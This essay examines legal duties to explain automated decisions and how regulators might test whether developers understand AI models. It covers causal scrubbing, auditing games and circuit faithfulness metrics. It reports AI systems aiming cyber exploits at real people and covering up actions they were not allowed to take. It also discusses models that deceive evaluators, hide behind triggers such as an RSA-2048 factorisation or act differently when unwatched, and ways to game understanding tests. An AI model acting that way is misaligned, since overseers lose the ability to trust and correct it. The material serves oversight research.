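In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said lenders must give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A second circular covered AI credit models and the bureau's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

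Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit. In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B to remove liability for lending practices that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, but the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists notices of refusal among the subjects the regulation covers. The commentary has no exemption for complex models. A lender that uses a neural network to refuse applicants therefore still needs accurate reasons, although the bureau no longer has a circular stating this requirement.

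### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The *EU AI Act* divides the work of explaining between the provider of a high-risk system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a bank deciding on a loan. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. Article 86 entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, covering the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

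Parliament added Article 86 of the AI Act late in the negotiations, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry. Article 86 covers credit scoring, and it goes further than the GDPR because it can apply when a human makes the final decision with a system's help. But the GDPR also covers some of these cases. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An applicant rejected on a score alone would therefore rely on the GDPR, while one whose loan officer weighed the score against other evidence might need Article 86.

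An amending law of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Article 13 will apply to credit scoring and similar uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 86 was not postponed and has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so a bank could plausibly argue today that Article 86 does not yet cover its scoring system. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also exempts systems already in use when the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

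### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 100 points under the formula

$$S = i + (35 - 2b) + r + p$$

where $i$ is yearly income in thousands of euros, $b$ is existing debt in thousands, $r$ is years at the current address, and $p$ is a mark from 0 to 40 for past payments. An applicant earns €20,000, owes €10,000, has lived at her address for ten years and has a payment mark of 35. She scores 80, and the bank's computer refuses her.

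| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Debt | 15 | 27 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| Payment record | 35 | 32 | 36 |

The bank could give her a ranking of the factors that counted against her. Under the American commentary, it could rank them by comparing her with either of two groups. Compared with applicants who barely passed, her biggest shortfall is in debt (12 points), followed by income (8). Compared with all applicants, it is in income (20 points), followed by debt (15). A letter that named both factors would satisfy the American rule. It might well fail under the GDPR, because it would tell her which data mattered but not how the bank used them. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the letter would supply the main elements of the decision, but the bank would also have to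 explain the computer's role.

A second kind of explanation states what change would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Given a model $f$, a person's data $x$ and a desired result $y'$, their method looks for altered data $x'$ that minimise

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + D(x, x').$$

The first term penalises altered data that miss the desired result, the second penalises large alterations, and raising $\lambda$ gives the first term more weight. Anyone who can run $f$ can do this without knowing how it works. Our applicant would have got her loan with an income of €40,000, or with no debt, or with an income of €30,000 and €5,000 of debt.

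This is the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested could suffice. With a sentence on the computer's role, it would probably satisfy Article 86 as well. American law is stricter because it requires the principal reasons for a denial. The applicant would also have passed if she had lived at her address for thirty years, but a letter that gave only this counterfactual would be no use to her and would omit those reasons. The bank decides how $D$ weighs a year of residence against €1,000 of income, so it has much control over which counterfactual she hears.

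The third option is to describe the mechanism, which here is the formula. A clerk could put it into three plain sentences that might satisfy the GDPR. If the bank used a neural network with millions of weights, the equivalent description would be a complex formula or a record of every step, which the CJEU ruled out. It would also fail in America unless someone extracted the principal reasons from it. So the explanation that goes deepest into the model is the least likely to satisfy any of these laws by itself.

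### When explanation methods disagree

If the bank used a neural network, it could not read each factor's contribution off a formula and would have to estimate it. One popular method, LIME, makes small changes to the applicant's data, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Another, SHAP, adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in output that each one makes.

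Explanation methods often give different answers about the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six methods on data that included loan applications and criminal records. The methods disagreed about which factors mattered most, about their order, and sometimes about whether a factor had helped or hurt. Data scientists who encountered such conflicts mostly resolved them with rules of thumb.

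The bank's two rankings can differ without anybody making a mistake, because each compares the applicant with different people and so measures something slightly different. American law deals with this by accepting several methods and letting the lender list several reasons. That is tolerable when the lists mostly overlap, but less so if a lender can choose the explanation that suits it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) made that objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They argued that the company that has to justify a decision usually also picks the method, and the person contesting it has no correct answer to appeal to.

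Later mathematical work made rankings of factors look less reliable and counterfactuals somewhat more so. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that SHAP and some related methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model would respond if a factor changed. Running the model repeatedly on changed data can do better if someone first specifies the question. Mechanistic interpretability has had similar trouble. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues point out that two peer-reviewed accounts of one mechanism conflicted until a third paper reconciled them.

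### Rudin's case for models that need no explaining

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that lenders and courts should avoid the problem by not using opaque models. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some cases, and the person reading it cannot tell whether their own case is one of them.

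Rudin also denies that black-box models are usually more accurate when the data consist of meaningful factors such as income or age. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. A short list of rules using age, sex and past offences predicted about as well. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

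One reply is that a model with a simple form can still be hard to follow. Lipton noted in a survey of interpretability three years earlier that a linear model can need so many heavily processed inputs that it becomes no easier to understand than a neural network. Companies also have a commercial reason to resist, because competitors can copy a rule that customers can read. The more serious limit is scope, because Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of named factors, and nobody has built a short list of rules that can write software or hold a conversation.

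I find little in these replies to justify using an opaque model for consumer loans when an interpretable one predicts as well. The proposal cannot be applied to frontier models, because no interpretable alternative to them exists.

### From one decision to every possible one

In June 2023, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, extended the demand for explanations to large language models by making explainability a central part of his plan for AI legislation. He wanted Americans to be able to ask why an AI had chosen one answer over another, and called this "one of the thorniest and most technically complicated issues we face", TIME reported. His supporters were thinking of decisions such as whether to grant bail. Others hoped for a very different use, which was to help developers notice when a system was trying to deceive them.

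The tools researchers built for loan models failed on large language models. Asking the models for their reasons also worked badly. In one experiment described by TIME, researchers told two models that a Christian and a Muslim had fled the scene of a bombing, and asked who had probably planted the bomb. The models tended to answer "Muslim" when they should have said that nobody could know, and their explanations did not mention bias.

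Sara Hooker, who then led the nonprofit research lab at the AI company Cohere, expected a general duty to explain either to stifle innovation or to go unenforced like the GDPR. The Vienna ruling has since made her view of GDPR enforcement look too pessimistic, because it showed that CK's right imposed definite requirements and that a company could not avoid them by citing complexity.

But CK was asking about a past decision. The agency knew what data it had used and what result the data had produced, and CK could say what was wrong with the agency's answer. Someone worried about a frontier model wants to know how it will respond to requests that nobody has typed yet. In the bank example, the applicant needs to know about $f$ at her own data $x$ and perhaps at a few nearby points. A rule meant to prevent disasters concerns $f$ at every $x$ the model might receive, including inputs that an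 attacker has designed to be unlike anything in the tests.

The loan formula also has four named inputs, so a reader can ask about each, whereas a language model accepts any text and has no agreed list of factors to rank or vary. The nurse whom the chatbot refused might be satisfied to hear that confirming her profession would have changed the answer, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from that about whether the same model would help someone build a weapon.

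There might also be nobody to complain. CK pursued her case through the Austrian courts because a company had turned her down and its explanation made no sense. If nobody has yet used a dangerous capability, there is no refused customer to notice a contradiction in the explanation, so the regulator has to find it without a complaint.

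## What test could show that a developer understands its model?

A regulator who tests a model's behavior to find dangers before anyone complains may miss them if the model is deceiving its testers. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger therefore proposed, in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), that evaluators should also judge how well the developer understands "what sort of model they got and why they got it". In the post and the discussion below it, he considered five possible tests, had doubts about all of them, and called finding a better one a critical open problem.

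### Why examine the developer as well as the model

Hubinger was writing shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, which an outside group had tested for the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. He liked such tests as a measure of what a model can do. Evaluators can train the model further on the task, and if it hides its ability it gets a high error, which pushes it to use the ability it has. But training doesn't push a model to stop pretending to share its developer's aims, because a model that pretends gets a low error, just as an honest one does.

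A deceptive model may be good at hiding its deception from anyone who checks it after training. A developer who finds a training process that never produces deception avoids this problem, which is why Hubinger suspects that detection could be harder than prevention. He worried that governments would settle on black-box testing by outsiders and treat a pass as proof of safety, leaving companies with little reason to work on prevention.

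Under Hubinger's proposal, the evaluator checks the developer's reasons for believing that the model is safe. Behavioural tests would continue, and developers would have to show more understanding as the model's capabilities grew. Hubinger expected the public to find this reasonable because, in his view, no other industry considers it normal to release powerful systems it does not understand. His claim goes a little too far, since regulators have approved some drugs based on trials before anyone knew how the drugs worked.

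Hubinger set two conditions for any such standard. First, it should be neutral between methods, partly because the best techniques may change and partly because companies would accept it more easily. He explicitly did not ask for a standard based on mechanistic interpretability. A developer might instead explain why its training process would not produce a deceptive model. Second, the standard must require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. Hubinger was not sure that anyone had yet understood a model that well.

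Meeting both conditions at once is hard. If a rule doesn't say what kind of evidence a developer must bring, examiners have to judge the evidence by what it lets the developer do, and they can't safely stage the disaster the rule is meant to prevent. One commenter added that science can refute theories but never prove them, so nobody could "prove" an understanding of a model. A regulator could accept that limit if a wrong account of the model would fail the test.

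### Causal scrubbing

The most exact of the five candidate tests comes from the nonprofit Redwood Research. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) describes an automatic check meant to replace researchers' judgement. A researcher first writes down a hypothesis about which parts of a model carry which information. Software then swaps activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis implies a swap is harmless. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

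Their toy example is a model that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A detects whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D checks whether at least one of them is. The third number and a part called C are supposed not to matter. The researcher runs the model on (5, 6, 7) but gives A the activation it would have on (8, 0, 4). Both 5 and 8 are greater than 3, so the swap should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. C can take its activation from any input. The software works back from the output to the input, making as many permitted swaps as it can, and repeats this for many randomly chosen inputs.

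The score compares three averages of the model's error, or loss: $L_m$ for the untouched model, $L_s$ for the model after the swaps, and $L_r$ when the software pairs the model's outputs with the wrong answers at random.

$$\text{loss recovered} = 100\% \times \frac{L_r - L_s}{L_r - L_m}$$

If the loss is 0.2 for the untouched model, 1.0 with random pairing and 0.4 with the swaps, the hypothesis recovers 75 percent of the gap between 1.0 and 0.2. A high score is evidence that the information named in the hypothesis is enough, on average, to reproduce the model's behaviour on the inputs in the dataset.

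Chan and colleagues tried the method on a small model that checks whether brackets balance. Their broad account of the model held up, but some of their detailed claims did not, and in some cases they had been more confident than the score justified. This is a good argument for some kind of test, because these researchers were experts working on a tiny model and had no reason to overrate their own understanding.

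As a legal standard, however, causal scrubbing has a flaw that Hubinger pointed out. A company could submit a copy of the model's own computation as its explanation, which amounts to claiming that every part of the model matters for every behaviour. The software may swap two activations only if the explanation gives them the same value, and here the explanation's values are the activations themselves. Every permitted swap therefore replaces a number with an identical number, so the loss does not change and the company scores 100 percent without having explained anything.

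Researchers can work around this. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a very broad hypothesis and making it more specific step by step while watching the score. They prefer specific explanations, other things being equal, but leave the definition of "specific" to future work. A researcher who wants to learn something will keep making the hypothesis more specific, whereas a company that wants a certificate has an incentive to keep it broad.

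A reply under Hubinger's post described work at Redwood to fix this problem. The researchers there were penalising larger explanations, with size measured by how many dimensions of the model's internal data stream the behaviour uses, according to the explanation. They also added an adversary, which tries to change the scrubbed model's predictions by restoring parts that the explanation treated as unimportant. The explanation "the whole model matters" would then receive the largest possible penalty, and an explanation that left out something important would fail against a competent adversary. But a rule based on this test would need a limit on size, and somebody would have to choose it.

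Averaging the loss can also hide rare but dangerous errors. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one request in a million, and the explanation is wrong about every such request. If each mistake adds 10 to the loss, the average rises by only 0.00001, which no examiner would notice. Hubinger wrote in the comments that a test of understanding needs worst-case guarantees, which hold for every input, and must not depend on a narrow set of examples. Otherwise it has the same weakness as testing behaviour. He thought that scrubbing over all the training data would help, but doubted that it would be enough. The method also accepts only explanations in the form of a diagram of the computation, so a developer with a sound argument about training would have nothing to submit.

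### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and other teams try to find it. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a game at Anthropic in which several teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, March 25* reports that another team, which could only send the model ordinary requests, failed.

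Hubinger objects that such games test the tools. A win shows that these investigators, using these tools, can tell a model with the planted fault from one without it. It does not show that the developer understands the model it is about to release, which may have faults that nobody would think of planting. He would still let a developer cite its record in these games as evidence that its tools are reliable. That seems right, since a laboratory's results on known samples similarly help us judge how far to trust its report on an unknown one.

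### Predicting what the model will do

Alternatively, a developer could forecast how its model will act in untried situations, and examiners could then run the model and score the forecasts. The examiners would not need to consider how the developer made the forecasts, so the test is about as neutral between theories of understanding as a test can be. It also tests the right thing, because whether a model will one day act against the people who run it is a question about its behaviour in a new situation.

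But examiners can mark forecasts only for situations they can create. Hubinger's shorthand for this problem is RSA-2048, a huge number that a security company published as a challenge because its two prime factors are so hard to find. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, so a model could behave well until a prompt contained the right pair. A tester who can't factor the number can't write that prompt. Few people expect this exact trigger, but a model could also start misbehaving when it sees convincing evidence that nobody is watching, and testers may find that just as hard to fake.

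Good forecasts may also need very little understanding. Hubinger thought that in 2023 the best preparation for forecasting would have been to study text from the web, because models learn to continue it. A developer could instead train a second, similar model and watch what it does, which would produce forecasts but no insight.

Examiners could block some of these shortcuts. They might forbid the developer to use any AI system on which it has not already passed the same test, or ask the developer to forecast how the model will respond after they alter some of its activations. Knowledge of web text would help little with the altered model, so a developer that forecast well would probably know something about the mechanism. I would count that as useful evidence but not as proof of safety, because if a model is imitating a harmless one, forecasts that treat it as harmless will keep coming true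 until the imitation stops.

### Removing data, and explaining failures afterwards

Developers can often suppress a fault by training the model on new examples, without knowing where the fault came from. In a comment on his own post, Hubinger suggested a harder exercise in which examiners find some behaviour, harmful or not, and the developer must change it only by removing training data. To succeed, the developer has to know what the model learned from which data.

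Taken literally, this would mean retraining the model for each exercise. A reader pointed out that nobody could afford that for models near the frontier, and Hubinger agreed, but hoped for a cheap approximation. Another reader had been looking at concept erasure, a family of techniques that delete the trace of a concept from a model. That is a weaker exercise, because the developer has to find where the concept is located in the model but not which data put it there. It has also become less clear what counts as "data", because so much of a current model's behaviour comes from rewards for completing tasks. Hubinger did not know whether passing would be sufficient or necessary for understanding. In any case, the test would cover only behaviour that the examiners had already noticed.

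His last candidate, requiring the developer to explain why a model failed each time it does, is the easiest to write into law. He thought that if AI advances slowly enough, a company that had explained exactly why every past failure occurred would have met a high standard, perhaps high enough to prevent later catastrophes. The EU's code of practice already requires a root cause analysis after a serious incident.

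Anthropic has since made this kind of work part of its interpretability team's job. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The team now puts much of its effort into finding out what a model was "thinking" when it did such things and what in the situation influenced it.

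Hindsight makes this test easier to pass than it looks, because several explanations may fit an incident and the company usually chooses which one to give. A stricter version would require the company to state which variations of the incident would cause the failure again and which would not, so that examiners could test them. Even then, the record would include only detected failures, so a model that hides its failures would have a shorter record than one that doesn't. Hubinger accepted that some failures might be unrecoverable, in which case the explanation would come too late.

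### What researchers have scored since 2023

Most later attempts to measure understanding score an explanation or a method rather than the developer. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* presented formal statistical tests for circuits and applied them to six that researchers had described. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal, meaning it contains nothing superfluous. The explanation "the whole model matters" would fail the test for minimality.

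The MIB benchmark scores methods by how well they locate circuits. According to Sengupta and colleagues, methods that estimate each component's contribution to an output often did better on it than sparse autoencoders, which are commonly used to sort activations into features. A developer could cite good scores on any of these measures, but an official would still have to decide how many circuits the developer must locate, and for which behaviours, to show that it understands the model.

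Meanwhile, two leading teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical safety problems and measure progress on them. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim mainly at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by taking them apart into components. It now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These changes make it unwise for a law to wait for a complete mechanistic account, but they don't undermine Hubinger's standard, which never depended on reverse-engineering.

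### Should a law require companies to scan their models?

Amodei, the best-known supporter of interpretability research, argued in April 2025 against making it compulsory. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably find a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and the weak points in its safeguards. But he thought the practice was too immature to mandate, since nobody could say what the law should require. He wanted governments instead to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which ones behaved more responsibly. He also wanted export controls on chips to China, so that democracies could use part of their lead to give interpretability time to catch up.

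He expected the scan to become reliable within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive before then, as early as 2026 or 2027. He called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

Amodei has since changed his mind about disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026), he wrote that transparency laws, export controls and the collection of data on jobs "are not enough", although they had felt like all that was possible. He now wanted compulsory testing and auditing, as for cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that fell short (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he conceded that even in Anthropic's reports on its models, which run to hundreds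 of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). He seems not to have changed his mind about scans, since his November principles do not require them.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-author Hiscott answered Amodei within weeks in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubted the whole programme. They thought it unlikely that anyone could compress the behaviour of a frontier model, whose weights fill terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If that were possible, the model could probably have been far smaller. A summary also has to drop rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They argued that AI researchers should begin with large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do, rather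 than with the equivalent of single molecules.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also attacked the field's record. In one study, a popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that a model relied on highlighted nearly the same parts after researchers had filled some of the model's layers with random numbers. Google DeepMind researchers worked intensively for months on a 70-billion-parameter model and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the field's returns "roughly nonexistent" and wanted it to get fewer resources.

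That verdict now looks too harsh if Anthropic's staff do need these tools to investigate real incidents, though the evidence that they do comes from the team that builds the tools. The point about rare cases has held up better, and it applies to any test that rewards a short explanation, including the size penalty meant to repair causal scrubbing. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended representation engineering, which also requires access to a model's internals. It finds patterns of activity spread across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for instance to make the model more honest. They therefore disagree with Amodei mostly about method, and a standard that does not favor a particular method would not have to settle that disagreement.

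Sengupta and colleagues want evidence from a model's internals to count now, and they want private bodies as well as the state to use it. A certifier could repeat a standard set of interventions on each new version of a model to confirm that its circuits still behave the same way. An insurer could examine the robustness of circuits that matter for safety, and a buyer could require traceability in the contract. Such parties have an advantage over an inspector because they don't need a pass mark. For example, an insurer that is only half convinced by the evidence can charge a higher premium.

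But the plan suits models that developers have designed for it, with separable modules, few active components and built-in logs for auditors. Sengupta and colleagues accept that these constraints reduce capability somewhat, and that central tools in the field do not yet scale to frontier models. A regulator who adopted the plan today would be telling companies how to build their next models but would learn little about the ones already in use.

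Much depends on whether the tools improve in time. In the April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic a goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". The team's new priorities suit that goal better than its old ones did, since detecting a problem doesn't require a full account of the mechanism. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, which may make unsafe behaviour easier to spot. But the task is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written output could reveal less.

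With about a year left, it is not clear how anyone would tell that Anthropic had succeeded. The essay gave no figure for "reliably" or "most". To know that a tool finds most of a model's problems, a company would need to know how many there are, and it knows that only for problems someone planted.

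## Can an explanation of a model's internals be shown to be true?

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they can check an explanation against what they planted. They can't do this for behaviour that the model learned in ordinary training. An examiner who receives a developer's explanation of such behaviour has to test it by experiment, changing the parts of the model that the explanation names and checking whether the output changes as predicted. These experiments can show that an explanation is wrong, but an explanation can also score highly and still badly mislead anyone who acts on it.

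### Activation patching

The standard experiment is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one component's activation with the activation that the same component had on a different input. The component is often an attention head, a unit that carries information from earlier tokens in a text to later ones. Suppose a model reads "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and correctly continues with "Mary". Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, divide the search for the responsible components into three runs of the model:

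1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the original sentence and saves every activation.
2. In the corrupt run, she gives it a similar sentence that lacks the crucial information, for example one with three unrelated names.
3. In the patch run, she repeats one of these runs but swaps in a single component's activation from the other. The rest of the model computes as usual.

She needs a score $F$ to compare the runs. A common choice is the model's raw score (logit) for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The effect of component $k$ is then

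$$\Delta(k) = F(\text{corrupt run with } k \text{ restored}) - F(\text{corrupt run}).$$

If $F$ is 3 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupt run and 2 after she restores one head, then $\Delta$ is 2, and restoring that head alone recovers two thirds of the model's preference for "Mary".

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupt run tests whether a component is enough to bring the behaviour back. Putting a corrupt activation into a clean run tests whether the model needs that component. These tests can disagree when two heads do the same job, because one head may be enough by itself even though the model can work without it. Lan and colleagues add that a badly chosen corrupt sentence can push activations into states the model rarely enters, which produces false effects. Measuring probabilities instead of logits can also change which components seem to matter most.

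### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a refined form of patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but to the researchers' knowledge the study was the most detailed attempt up to that time to trace a natural behaviour through a language model from start to finish.

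The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use that information to keep later heads from attending to "John", and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues removed heads by replacing their activations with averages over sentences with three unrelated names.

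They also proposed three criteria that researchers still use to judge circuits. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average score with everything outside $C$ removed. The symbol $\setminus$ means "without".

- The circuit is faithful if it scores about as well as the model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- It is complete if the two scores stay close whatever the researcher removes from both. For every set $K$ of parts of the circuit, $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ must be small.
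- It is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. For every part $v$ there must be some set $K$ of other parts such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well changes the circuit's score a great deal.

### Two heads that do the same job

A toy case shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose attention heads A and B can each make a chatbot give instructions for a poison without the other. The score is 1 if the instructions appear and 0 if they don't. The developer's explanation names only A.

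| | Whole model | Circuit in the explanation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The faithfulness gap is $|1 - 1| = 0$, a perfect result. An inspector who trusted it would conclude that disabling A stops the instructions. The developer would disable A, and the chatbot would keep giving them through B. The inspector could have foreseen this from the completeness gap, which is 1.

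Suppose a model can do a task with either of two heads, A and B. A correct explanation includes both, but removing only one at a time makes each look unnecessary because the other still works. Under the definition of minimality, the researcher can remove B first. Removing A then lowers the score from 1 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit.

GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors models with backup parts.

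The published circuit includes these backup heads. The whole model scored 3.56 on average and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, which makes it 87 percent faithful. Every head passed the minimality test, although some contributed only about 1 percent of the original score.

Completeness was harder to check, since 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and then whole groups of similar heads, and the gaps were small. But when they built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most, they found gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the model's entire score. They could not say what the heads in most of these sets had in common. The same explanation would pass if an examiner picked sets at random but fail if the examiner searched for bad cases. A rule that requires completeness should specify how to search for bad cases, since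 a developer has little reason to search hard voluntarily.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so an official who ranked the two explanations by faithfulness would have preferred it. But it was the worse explanation, since random removals quickly showed that it was incomplete.

The most persuasive evidence for the circuit may be a successful prediction. If the model picks the right name by finding the one that appears only once, then an extra mention of Mary should lead it to favor the wrong name more often. When the researchers added a sentence about Mary's good day, the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 percent to 23 percent. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. Even so, the explanation led them to an unfamiliar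 failure, and a score on familiar sentences can't provide that kind of evidence.

### Scores that change with the method

The figure of 87 percent depends heavily on how the researchers removed parts of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that anyone running such a test must make:

- how finely to divide the model into parts;
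- whether to remove whole components or single connections between them;
- what to put in place of the activations removed;
- whether to do this at every token or only at some;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupt one;
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it.

No two of seven earlier studies had made all the same choices. When Miller and colleagues varied the choices for Wang's circuit, some methods gave scores above 100 percent, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit rated the wrong name higher. The method that matches Wang's hypothesis most closely, removing single connections at specific tokens, had a median score well over 100 percent.

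A circuit's score can even depend on whether researchers average the results before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the model scores 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 2 and 1.5. Averaging first gives $3.5/5$, or 70 percent. Working out a percentage for each sentence gives 50 and 150, which average to 100 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures from the same circuit by averaging the percentages.

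As with causal scrubbing, an average can hide failures in particular cases. Scores for the middle half of the test sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend testing the worst case as well as the average.

The way researchers remove a part of a model helps to define what they are explaining, so not all of this variation is due to sloppy measurement. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny model that engineers had compiled directly from a program, so its workings were known. The program calculates what share of the letters so far are x's. One connection carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every text. If a researcher removes this connection by setting it to zero, the model loses the positions, so the connection belongs in the circuit. But if she replaces its contents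 with those from another text, the positions stay the same, so the connection doesn't belong. In an earlier study, three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to miss part of the right answer. All three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the right answer using the same kind of removal as the methods.

A similar problem arises over what a circuit consists of. Many researchers describe a circuit as a set of connections, but when they test it, they keep every outgoing connection of each component involved. Makou and colleagues found that this made a circuit appear up to 85 percentage points more accurate than it did when the test kept only the connections named.

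A legal pass mark of 90 percent faithfulness, for example, would mean very little by itself, because a developer could try several methods and report the most flattering result. A regulator could prescribe the method, much as boiler rules fix the pressure, but that choice would also determine what the explanation has to cover. For the chatbot that refuses to tell a nurse a lethal dose, one method of removal might require an explanation of how the model recognises a medical question. Under another, the explanation would only have to cover how the model refuses once it has recognised the question. Officials would have to decide which of these they want explained.

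### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a single method can produce many explanations of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate (a simple operation such as AND or OR). Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

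They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network where it fitted. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect fits, with at least one for each algorithm. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but it stopped falling at about four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

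Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in larger models than in toy networks, but say that anyone who believes so has to show it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, have since found the problem in GPT-2, on the same task of choosing a name. After their software found one circuit, it searched for another, with a penalty for each connection it reused. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero.

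Chen and colleagues also removed each circuit separately and ran the rest of the model. Accuracy fell to about 46 percent in both cases, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Removing the smaller circuit left more than nine tenths of the other circuit's connections in place, so neither result proves that the researchers had found the mechanism, though either would look like proof on its own. In another experiment, they found a circuit of just three connections, and could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

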